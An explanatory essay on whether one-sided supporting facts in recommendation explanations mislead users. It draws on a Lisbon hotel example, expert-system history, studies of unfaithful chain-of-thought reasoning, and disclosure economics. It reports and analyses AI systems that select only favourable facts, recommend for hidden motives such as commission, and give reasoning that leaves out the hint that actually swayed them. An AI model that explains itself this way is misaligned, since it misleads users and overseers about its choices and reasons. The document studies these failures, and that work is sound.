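# Whether Added Supporting Facts in an Explanation Mislead Users into Trusting a Recommendation

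## Recommendations, explanations and supporting facts

Advice-giving systems are computer programs that propose a choice or an answer, usually to a person who makes the final decision. Shopping sites, medical decision aids and chatbots all do this, and many also give reasons. Designers have long used reasons to win users' confidence. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach trace the practice to the early expert systems, which reached their conclusions by applying a chain of rules. But reasons may win users' confidence in bad advice as well as good.

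Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for a hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant recommends one after looking at ten facts about it, all roughly equally important to her. Four count in its favour: the hotel is close to the station, the price covers breakfast, the rooms are new and cancellation is free. The other six count against it. The street is noisy at night, the price is above her budget, there is no lift, the wifi is slow, recent guests complain about dirty bathrooms, and there is a building site next door. The assistant shows her only the four favourable facts, all of which are true.

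Similar products already exist. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) describes an assistant that recommends a hotel and reserves it in the same conversation. Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026) points out that an assistant drawing up the shortlist also influences which properties a traveller considers. The Lisbon case does not depend on how these products behave, and a human travel agent could read out the same four facts.

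### The basic terms

A **recommendation** is a proposed choice or answer that the user may accept or reject. The traveller can book the hotel or look elsewhere. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe the same arrangement for AI, in which the system makes a recommendation, with or without an explanation, and a human makes the final decision. Psychologists had already described human advice in a similar way. In their judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) takes this framework as its starting point.

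The recommendation in the Lisbon case is right if the hotel suits the traveller better than the others she could have booked. Six facts against four make it a doubtful choice, but it could still be right, since the other hotels in her price range may be worse. She may find out after a night there, or she may never know, because she will not stay in the hotels she passed over.

An **explanation** is whatever the system adds to inform the user about this particular decision. Nunes and Jannach allow text, pictures or both but exclude general background, so a guide to Lisbon's neighbourhoods would not count.

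A **supporting fact** is a statement in an explanation that counts in favour of the recommendation. Being near the station counts in favour of the hotel even if the hotel is a poor choice overall. A supporting fact may have helped to produce the recommendation (a used reason), or the assistant may have added it afterwards (an added fact).

An explanation that gives only facts in favour is **one-sided**. Had the assistant shown all ten facts, its explanation would have been **two-sided**. Nunes and Jannach, reviewing literature they collected in 2016, found explanations that set out pros and cons in only 17 of 190 techniques and tools. The rest were not necessarily one-sided, since the most common content by far was a trace of the system's reasoning steps. It is easy to get a one-sided case from today's language models, the programs behind chatbots. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in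 *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, treat it as common practice to generate an explanation after the answer to justify it.

A one-sided explanation can be honest and complete, as when a hotel has four good points and no bad ones and the assistant lists all four. The traveller would see the same list if the hotel also had bad points and the assistant left them out. The cases differ in the **selection**, the rule the assistant used to show some facts and leave others out, but the traveller cannot see that rule.

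**Trust** is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on the system, while **reliance** is the behaviour of following its recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) criticise research on AI advice for its heavy use of trust measures, which do not show whether people follow the right advice. A user can have one without the other. A traveller who distrusts the assistant may still book the hotel it recommends because it is late and her phone is nearly dead, and another may trust it completely but stay with a cousin instead.

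### Four outcomes

The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the traveller either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

**Overreliance** is following a recommendation that is wrong, and **underreliance** is rejecting one that is right. Papers use different names for these cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, uses "detrimental adherence" for overreliance and "detrimental override" for underreliance.

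A traveller who books every hotel the assistant recommends will never underrely, and one who ignores every recommendation will never overrely, but neither has good **discrimination**, which is how well users tell right recommendations from wrong ones, regardless of how often they accept. An explanation might make users more willing to accept right and wrong recommendations alike, which would reduce underreliance and increase overreliance without improving discrimination. A rise in bookings alone therefore can't establish whether users have become better at judging hotels.

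The table leaves out what the traveller would have done without advice. If she had already chosen this hotel, her booking shows that she agreed with the assistant, but perhaps not that she depended on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter scheme that also records the user's first decision. Under that scheme, overreliance means that the user started with the right choice, received wrong advice and switched. The table counts any acceptance of a wrong recommendation as overreliance, which is the wider and more common use of the word.

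The other qualification is that "overreliance", as the table uses the word, describes a bad result and does not imply that the traveller was careless. Fok and Weld object to judging people by outcomes, since consulting the best doctor in the world is not a mistake even if the treatment fails. They would ask instead whether the system could be expected to do better than the person on her own. If the assistant has an excellent record and the traveller knows nothing about Lisbon, accepting its proposal may be sensible even when this particular hotel is a bad one.

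### The worry, stated as an argument

The case against the four supporting facts has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The assistant chose the facts because they support the recommendation.
2. It could usually have found such facts for a wrong recommendation too.
3. Users become more confident on reading them.
4. Users do not discount enough for the choosing.

So users accept more wrong recommendations than they would if the assistant had given no reasons.

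The premise about choosing describes a procedure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality, illustrates in *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction and one contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who starts by writing at the foot of the page that box B has the diamond. He then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and leaves out every sign that favours box A. Yudkowsky argues that the list can't make the conclusion any more reliable, because the conclusion was fixed before the signs were written down. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who writes down all the signs first and works out the conclusion from them. The booking assistant examined all ten facts, as the inquirer would, but then reported them as the arguer would.

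An assistant can plausibly find supporting facts for a wrong hotel recommendation as well as for a right one. Almost any hotel that stays in business has a few good points, and an assistant that may pick four facts out of ten will seldom lack favorable ones. Language models add to the supply because, as Palod and colleagues observe, they readily produce a palatable explanation for an answer with no guarantee that the answer is correct. Finding support for a wrong recommendation is much less plausible when supporting facts are hard to find unless the recommendation is right. For example, if a program reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route, the drawing nearly proves that the report is correct.

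The remaining premises are about people. The traveller can reasonably become somewhat more confident, because she has learned four true and welcome things about the hotel. LessWrong, a discussion site for Yudkowsky's subject, uses the term *Filtered evidence* for evidence that someone selected because it supports (or opposes) a hypothesis. Its entry on the term says that such evidence may mislead badly but can still be useful to a careful reader. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. The fourth premise is therefore about how much users discount such evidence. It assumes that there is a correct discount, which a probability calculation can supply for the hotel, and holds that users discount too little.

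The argument doesn't require anyone to lie or intend harm. A company may want its explanations both to help customers choose well and to sell rooms. In *On the Use of Opinionated Explanations to Rank and Justify Recommendations*, Muhammad, Lawlor and Smyth say that explanations help users make better decisions and turn more browsers into buyers. But these aims can conflict. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims of explanations, including effectiveness (helping people decide well), trust and persuasiveness, and cautions that they may be incompatible. In the Lisbon example, the four facts help bring in bookings, but the traveller would decide better with all ten.

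The argument also has gaps. Its premises concern confidence and its conclusion concerns acceptance, so it must assume that a more confident traveller is more likely to book. It also leaves out right recommendations. If supporting facts raise acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike, and the assistant is usually right, users could be better off on balance even though they overrely more often. How much that matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, since a wrong diagnosis is worse than a dull weekend in a noisy hotel.

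### The opposing view

Without reasons, the traveller has only the name of a hotel. In Fok and Weld's maze example, a person who is told only that a way out exists, and who does not want to solve the maze herself, must either trust the answer blindly or disregard it, without using her own judgement in either case. Someone who worries about misplaced trust should find the bare recommendation worse than one given with the four facts, because it offers nothing to examine.

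She can treat the supporting facts as claims to test. She can check on a map how far the station is. She can notice that the station is of no use to her because she is coming by car, and conclude that the assistant has misjudged what she wants. If the list of merits does not mention price or noise, she may ask about both. CNA Luxury's *AI can plan your holiday* describes a real traveller, Jeanne Lim, who does much the same. She lets AI narrow the search, then checks prices, reads reviews, looks at photographs and finds the property on a map before she books.

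Researchers expected explanations to expose errors because a wrong answer often rests on a bad reason, and a person who sees the reason may recognise that it is bad. In Fok and Weld's example, a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, which should alarm any doctor who sees it.

Those who defend giving reasons can add that underreliance also does harm. A traveller who dismisses a good recommendation because it came from a machine misses out on a good hotel, and the consequences may be much more serious when a doctor does the same. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the criticism that "supporting explanations", which argue for the system's answer, cause overreliance. It hypothesizes that the same explanations could help when a user's trust is low, by stopping her from rejecting sound advice while also leading her to examine the explanation more critically.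 According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), a convincing but badly chosen explanation can lead people to follow flawed output, and one that is unfaithful or too complicated can make them reject output that would have helped.

The two views disagree most sharply about what checking achieves. The doctor in the lung example catches the error because the explanation shows the faulty reason. Fok and Weld concede that this is rare, and that a system often makes a bad decision for a credible reason, which they label "plausible but wrong". The error is harder to catch in the hotel example. Each of the four facts is a good reason to stay there, and any fault in the recommendation lies in the six that the assistant left out. If the traveller checks the station, the breakfast, the rooms and the cancellation terms, she will find them all as described, and she may well book with more confidence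 than before. Lim's habit of reading the reviews would have revealed the dirty bathrooms, but nothing in the explanation suggested that the traveller should look.

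## Reasons the system used and reasons added afterwards

A traveller who asks the booking assistant "why this hotel?" may want to know why the assistant recommended it or why it is a good place to stay. "It is close to the station" could answer either question. The sentence gives a used reason if the assistant ranked hotels by their distance from the station, and an added fact if it ranked them by something else and looked up the distance only when writing the explanation. The sentence is true and worded the same way in both cases, so the traveller may mistake an added fact for the reason the assistant chose the hotel.

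In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) distinguishes a "decision explanation", which covers the steps that led to a solution, from a "world explanation", which covers the solution itself or something else in the world, such as how the heart works. In research on language models, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *From Plausible to Actionable* between faithful and plausible explanations. A **faithful** explanation correctly reports the reasons the system used, whether or not they are good reasons. A **plausible** explanation is one that people find convincing, or that resembles the reasons a person would give. An explanation can have either property without the other.

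### From rule traces to justifications

Designers of expert systems encountered this distinction early. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, reports that the program's explanations began partly as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randy Davis later replaced RULE with WHY, which users could repeat to trace the reasoning from the current rule up to the program's overall goal, and added HOW, which let them trace down through the other branches.

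These traces were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it was running. But the rules did not include their medical justification. The team attributed many of MYCIN's inadequate answers to missing "support knowledge", the links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. A physician could see which rule MYCIN had applied but not whether it was medically sound.

Swartout (1983) studied this problem in *XPLAIN*, using a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in doses not much larger than the useful ones. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked how it calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, and a trace could provide the answer. Another asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer that himself, explaining that the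 patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

The program's explanations left out medical knowledge of this kind. When asked how it dealt with calcium, it printed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the level in the blood was above 10. It did not tell the doctor that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmers relied on this fact when they wrote the program, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

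The easy remedy was for a programmer to write out the medical reason and have the computer display it on request. Swartout objected that someone could later change the program and forget to change the text, so the explanation would no longer match what the program did. His own system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write the digitalis program. The automatic programmer drew on stored medical facts and principles for acting on them, such as giving less of a drug when some other finding makes its harmful effects worse. It searched the facts for findings that become dangerous in combination with extra digitalis, found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a check for each, and kept a record of these steps. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN used the record to give the medical reason.

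XPLAIN's justification therefore answers both of the traveller's questions. The fact about potassium is a good reason to lower the dose, and it is also one the system used, because it shaped the program that recommends the dose.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, credit Swartout with the requirement they call fidelity. For people to trust an explanation, it must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the system must generate it from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. A system can meet this requirement and still choose which facts to show. Moore and Paris describe a system that advises programmers to replace one Lisp command with another, and that plans its text with the explicit goal of persuading them. It has information on many differences between the two commands but presents the one that affects how easy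 programs are to maintain, which is sensible because the programmer wants easier maintenance. But a designer could use the same method to select only the differences that favour the replacement, and all of them would still come from the system's own knowledge.

### Reconstructive explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989) deliberately made explanations less dependent on the system's reasoning. They argued then, and again in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than its users. An effective explanation often had to reorganise the reasoning and "bring to bear additional information to support the result". They called this reconstructive explanation.

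The **line of reasoning** is the path the system followed to its recommendation. The **line of explanation** is a path that a separate process works out afterwards for the user. This process makes plausible connections between parts of the line of reasoning and adds information from other sources, such as textbooks. For example, a booking assistant might choose a hotel by comparing the traveller's past bookings with those of thousands of other customers. Its line of explanation could be the much shorter argument that she will not need a taxi, because she arrives late by train and the hotel is near the station.

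Wick gives several reasons for separating a system's explanation from its own reasoning. A separate explainer can give users an account they can follow even when the system's method is too complicated for them, so engineers need not choose a simpler method just because it is easier to explain. Human experts also rebuild their explanations from partial memory and general knowledge, since they do not remember every step they took. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are good. He adds that explaining can expose errors, as when someone describes a work problem to a colleague and notices something they had missed. A program that tries to justify a rule it has learned from experience might find exceptions to the rule in the same way.

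However, the user can no longer be sure that a reconstructed explanation includes whatever decided the case. A physician who found a bad reason in MYCIN's trace had found a fault in MYCIN, but a bad reason in a reconstructed explanation may come from the explainer alone. Even if she finds nothing wrong with the explanation, the recommendation may still rest on a mistake she has not seen.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built RIETO, a reconstructive explainer for plans to machine metal parts, and asked whether such explanations deceive the user. They accept that this objection holds for developers, who need a trace to check that the planning system works properly. But they argue that the end user mostly wants to know whether the plan is any good. A separate explainer can judge that using knowledge the planning system had to ignore,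 and can even criticise the plan. In their view, an explanation misleads the end user when its arguments favour a plan far from the one that would work best in practice, and it matters much less whether those arguments match the planning system's own steps.

This defence depends on the explainer being able to contradict the recommendation, and RIETO can do so only under certain conditions. If the user asks why the cutting speed is 500, RIETO collects the rules about cutting speed that apply to the job, then keeps those that agree with the proposed plan. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this step biases the explanation towards the plan. If no rule agrees, RIETO tells the user that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that disagree. But if one rule agrees and five disagree, it shows only the one that agrees. To see the other five, the user has to propose a different speed and ask "Why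 not?", or ask for everything RIETO has on the subject.

Some evidence suggests that users respond well to being told why a conclusion is reasonable. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a study in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The study compared three types of explanation: a trace of the system's steps, a justification of those steps, and an account of its general strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the most effective at changing their attitudes towards the system.

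This evidence is modest because it comes from only 20 people, all auditors. It concerns whether they accepted advice and does not show that they became better at telling good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. In those fields, a user who accepts bad advice because of a good justification may not find out for a long time, if at all.

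### Language models

A reconstructive explainer in the 1990s needed a knowledge base and rules for searching it. A language model needs neither, because it can simply generate text that gives fitting reasons for an answer it has already produced. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the model generates its explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it arrived at that answer. The explanation may read like a report of the model's reasoning even when it is closer to a reconstruction.

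Chain of thought is a technique that asks a model to reason before it answers, but the model may have settled on its answer before it writes the first step. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps constructed afterwards to rationalise an answer that was already fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this by replacing the model's written reasoning with dots, or with misleading reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did little to produce it. The answer may still be correct, and most users would want a model to ignore misleading reasoning, but the written reasoning is then not the reason for the answer.

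Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. He planted a known influence and checked whether the models' output acknowledged it.

1. The model answered the question without any hint.
2. Young asked the same question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In one version, a Stanford professor believed that answer to be correct. In another, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation.
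3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. For each switch, a separate language model judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint or left it out of account.

The five types of hint that added text to the question produced 10,276 switches. The judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The figure was 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion, so in almost half of those switches the model adopted the professor's answer without presenting his opinion as a reason.

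The figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. With another method, Young first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and consulted a panel of three models only when none appeared. The overall acknowledgement rate was then 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%. The models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often in passing, while the argument appeared to rest on something else, so a reader could see the true cause mentioned without recognising it.

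Most users read the final answer and not the long reasoning before it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Some of this gap is expected because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but users who read only the answer still don't see what changed it.

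Exam questions with planted hints are quite different from hotel advice, and Young notes that his hints were more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have raised the rate of acknowledgement. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more general doubt about tests that alter the input, because language models can give different answers to the same question and may change an answer because of a missing comma. A changed answer therefore does not prove that the hint caused the change. Young reduced this risk by using settings that limit random variation and counting only switches to the hinted answer. But he asked each question only once with each hint, so some switches may have had other causes.

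Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints are planted. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that models gave logically contradictory justifications on realistic questions because they leaned towards one answer, either yes or no. In recommender systems, *FIRE* (2025) found fluent explanations that did not reflect the system's decisions at all. In one of its examples, the full explanation for an Amazon product was "this is a great movie".

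The method in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) could be applied to the hotel more directly. It changes one fact in a question, measures the effect on the model's answer, and compares that effect with the influence implied by the model's explanations. If someone changed the hotel's record to place it three kilometres from the station, and the assistant recommended it just as readily as before, then distance from the station had little influence on the recommendation, even if the explanation gave it as a reason.

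Some evidence shows that model explanations do contain real information about how models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's own explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But a user reading a single explanation still can't tell how much of it reflects how the model decided.

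### Three explanations for one hotel

A traveller can be misled about why the assistant chose a hotel without being misled about the hotel itself. Suppose the assistant chose the Lisbon hotel solely because that hotel pays the highest commission, and the traveller is arriving by train with a heavy suitcase.

In one version, the assistant writes that the hotel is close to the station. It added this fact after choosing the hotel, so the explanation is unfaithful, but the fact is true and matters to the user. She now has a more accurate view of the hotel, and any mistake she makes is about the assistant. She may suppose that it compares hotels by location, and so may not check a map when it recommends one in Porto the following month.

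Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems too strong here, because the traveller can check the distance to the station herself, and a short walk is just as useful to her however the assistant made its choice. Their warning is more convincing when she cannot check the facts, or when she is relying on the assistant to have weighed things it does not mention. They also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than faithful accounts of its reasoning, which is good advice for the traveller.

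In another version, the assistant writes that the hotel has free parking. This is true, and it is a plausible reason because many guests want parking, but this guest has no car. If she counts the parking in the hotel's favour, she will think the hotel suits her better than it does. A label saying the fact was added afterwards would correct her view of how the assistant chose the hotel, but the parking would still be irrelevant to her.

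Finally, the assistant might admit that it chose the hotel for the commission. This explanation is faithful, but the commission is a bad reason to recommend a hotel. The traveller learns almost nothing about the hotel from it, though she does learn something important about the assistant. She should therefore give the recommendation little weight, without concluding that the hotel is bad.

A bad reason can also be harder to recognise. Suppose instead that the assistant chose the hotel because an out-of-date listing described the street as quiet, and gives the quiet street as its reason. The explanation is faithful, but the traveller now wrongly believes that a noisy street is quiet. Faithfulness is therefore not sufficient for a correct belief about the hotel, nor is it necessary, as the remark about the station shows. Faithfulness is more useful for judging the assistant and deciding how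 far to rely on it about things the explanation does not cover.

A ban on added facts would also fail to address the original Lisbon example. If the four favourable facts helped produce that recommendation, the explanation correctly reports reasons the system used. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies a stricter standard, under which reasoning that omits critical factors is not a reliably faithful account. *From Hallucination to Scheming* separately classifies valid-sounding arguments that stress supporting considerations and play down the rest as "pragmatic distortion". By either standard, an explanation can be at fault even if the system used every reason it gives.

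## How true facts can mislead

All four facts about the Lisbon hotel are true, and the traveller can check them, but reading them may still leave her worse off. How much worse depends on the rule the assistant used to choose the facts and on how much she knows about that rule.

### What counts as misleading

An explanation **misleads** a user if it leads her to form a less well-founded belief or make a worse choice than she would have with the recommendation alone. It can do this without containing a false statement, and some advisers deliberately mislead people with true statements.

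A user's belief is well founded if she is as confident as her evidence warrants, including what she knows about how the assistant chose its facts. A well-founded belief can still be false, and a sensible choice can still turn out badly, so the fair test of an explanation is how users choose over many similar cases.

The definition compares the explanation with the recommendation alone. If it compared the explanation with a list of all ten facts, nearly every short explanation would count as misleading, including many that help.

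### The hotel calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant's recommendations are right 60% of the time, and that each of the ten facts about a recommended hotel has a 70% chance of being favourable if the recommendation is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Also suppose that, once we know whether the recommendation is right, knowing one fact does not help to predict another.

The **likelihood ratio** of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a favourable fact, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. For an unfavourable fact, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

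Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the recommendation is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A 60% chance of being right gives odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.5 give 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%.

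A traveller who takes the four facts at face value multiplies her odds by 1.75 four times:

1.5 × 1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75 = 14.07

That is a probability of 14.07 ÷ 15.07, or about 93%. Her arithmetic would be correct if the assistant had chosen four topics before looking at the hotel and then reported whatever it found, because four good results out of four would then be strong evidence.

But the assistant looked at ten facts and picked four good ones. Suppose it does this whenever at least four of the ten are favourable, and otherwise gives no reasons. The list then tells the traveller only that the hotel has at least four good points out of ten. The binomial formula gives the chance of that by adding up the chances of exactly four, exactly five and so on up to ten. The total is 0.989 if the recommendation is right and 0.618 if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.60:

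1.5 × 1.60 = 2.40, or about 71%

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 hotel recommendations, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. It can find four favourable facts for 594 of the right ones and 247 of the wrong ones. When a traveller sees four favourable facts, the recommendation therefore has a 71% chance of being right (594 out of 841).

If she sees all ten facts, she also has to halve her odds six times:

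1.5 × 1.75⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 0.22, or about 18%

Under a different selection rule, the assistant lists every favourable fact it finds, and the traveller knows that it looked at ten. A list of four then means that the other six are unfavourable, so she should arrive at 18% without seeing them.

| What she sees | How the assistant chose | Chance that the recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable facts | It fixed four topics before looking | 93% |
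| Four favourable facts | It shows four whenever it has at least four | 71% |
| Four favourable facts | It shows every favourable fact | 18% |
| All ten facts | It shows everything | 18% |

If every favourable fact is shown, a shorter list should lower the traveller's confidence in the hotel even further. Seeing only three true facts in its favour should bring that confidence down from 60% to about 6%, because the seven facts left out must count against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and someone censors some of the points. A weak argument for a claim can rationally lower belief in it, since a speaker with better arguments would have used them.

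In practice, the traveller rarely knows which rule the assistant followed. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to have fixed four topics in advance or to show four good facts whenever it can. The right answer is then about 74%, much closer to the 71% for an assistant that picks its facts than to the 93% for one that fixes its topics. Picking produces four good facts far more often, so a list of only good facts suggests that the assistant picked them.

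### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin to show how true facts can mislead. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the probability is 89%. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%.

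He draws the same lesson from the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, revealing an empty room, and she may switch to door 3. If the host always opens another door that leads to an empty room, she should switch, because door 3 then has the prize two times in three. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, the remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay with door 1. So she needs to consider both that the room is empty and how likely this host was to open that door.

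The timing of a list can matter too. In a reply to a reader of the essay, Yudkowsky describes someone listening to the clever arguer hired to sell box B. The listener's confidence should climb as the arguer makes each point, then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he evidently has no more points to make. In the hotel example, if the assistant reads out every favourable fact one at a time, the traveller's confidence should rise from 60% to 61% after two facts, 64% after three and 71% after four. When the assistant stops there, it should fall to 18%.

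A second speaker with the opposite motive can correct much of the false impression. Yudkowsky points out that courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two boxes, but worse when a question has many possible answers. The choice of hotel has many, since dozens of places in Lisbon would suit the traveller, and no one is there to argue against the one the assistant has chosen.

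### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have argued that choosing which true facts to disclose should not mislead anybody. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples there are. He may keep quiet or be vague, but he cannot lie because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

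The seller can foresee this. A seller with 100 apples announces them, so a buyer who hears no number can infer that the seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then has a reason to announce those, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Economists call this **unravelling**. Grossman assumes that the seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest motive to mislead. He finds that even this seller cannot mislead a rational buyer.

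Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a model much closer to the booking assistant. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and his best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that assuming the buyer can tell is extreme, since it in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

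He then considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the weakest one he reported. With a limit of four, this matches the assistant that shows four favourable facts whenever it can. Each of the hotel's facts is either good or bad, and the weakest one on the list is good, so the missing facts could be either. The buyer should therefore settle at 71%. Without the limit, she would treat the six missing facts as bad and settle at 18%. The limit helps the hotel because it gives the assistant an innocent reason for leaving facts out.

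Other assumptions also fail. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight that the basic argument needs, including that quality lies on a single scale, buyers are all alike, sellers know their own quality, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers have rational expectations about products whose sellers stay silent. Travellers are not all alike. The lack of a lift matters to someone with a heavy suitcase but not to someone with a rucksack, so an assistant that doesn't mention it may not be hiding anything.

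The assistant may also be silent because it lacks information. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Dye (1985) with showing that when some sellers lack information about their goods, sellers of poor goods can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. This makes silence weaker evidence of a flaw. With the probabilities used above, 42% of recommended hotels are noisy. If the assistant always knows about street noise and mentions it only when the street is quiet, its silence means the hotel is noisy. But if it has no noise data for half of all hotels, its silence raises the chance of noise only from 42% to 59%.

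Dranove and Jin also describe sellers who stay silent. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones do not, and restaurants did not usually display their hygiene reports until the law required it. They suggest that patients may keep believing their hospital is above average when it discloses nothing. They offer these partly as casual observations, but sellers would find it hard to stay silent if every customer took silence to mean the worst.

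Unravelling is therefore a good guide to how the traveller should read a list, but it doesn't reliably predict what companies will include. It works best for facts that are easy to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who states where he trained, which is easy to verify, with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is not.

### A rational judge whom a prosecutor can steer

Even a user who perfectly discounts what an adviser tells her can do what he wants more often than she would with full information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The law requires him to report the full result of any investigation, but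 he chooses what to investigate, and the judge knows what he chose.

His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt three times in seven. Among 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants get a result that points to guilt.
- So do 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
- The other 40 innocent defendants get a result that clears them.

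The judge sees 60 results that point to guilt and knows that half of them are correct, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60 people. A complete investigation would have led her to convict only the 30 who are guilty.

The judge's beliefs are correct. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to the true figure of 30%. A rational person's beliefs always average to the probability she started with, whatever the adviser does. But the judge must either convict or acquit, and the prosecutor exploits this by raising her belief in guilt to 50%, just enough for her to convict, in as many cases as possible. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation leaves her no better or worse off.

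Unlike Grossman's seller, the prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it, so his power comes from deciding what to find out. A booking company has similar power if it decides not to collect noise data, since it will then have nothing to conceal. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this sense as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the recipient understands how that information was produced. This is a strong assumption to make about travellers, but it is useful here because it separates the effect of the selection from the effect of the user's mistakes.

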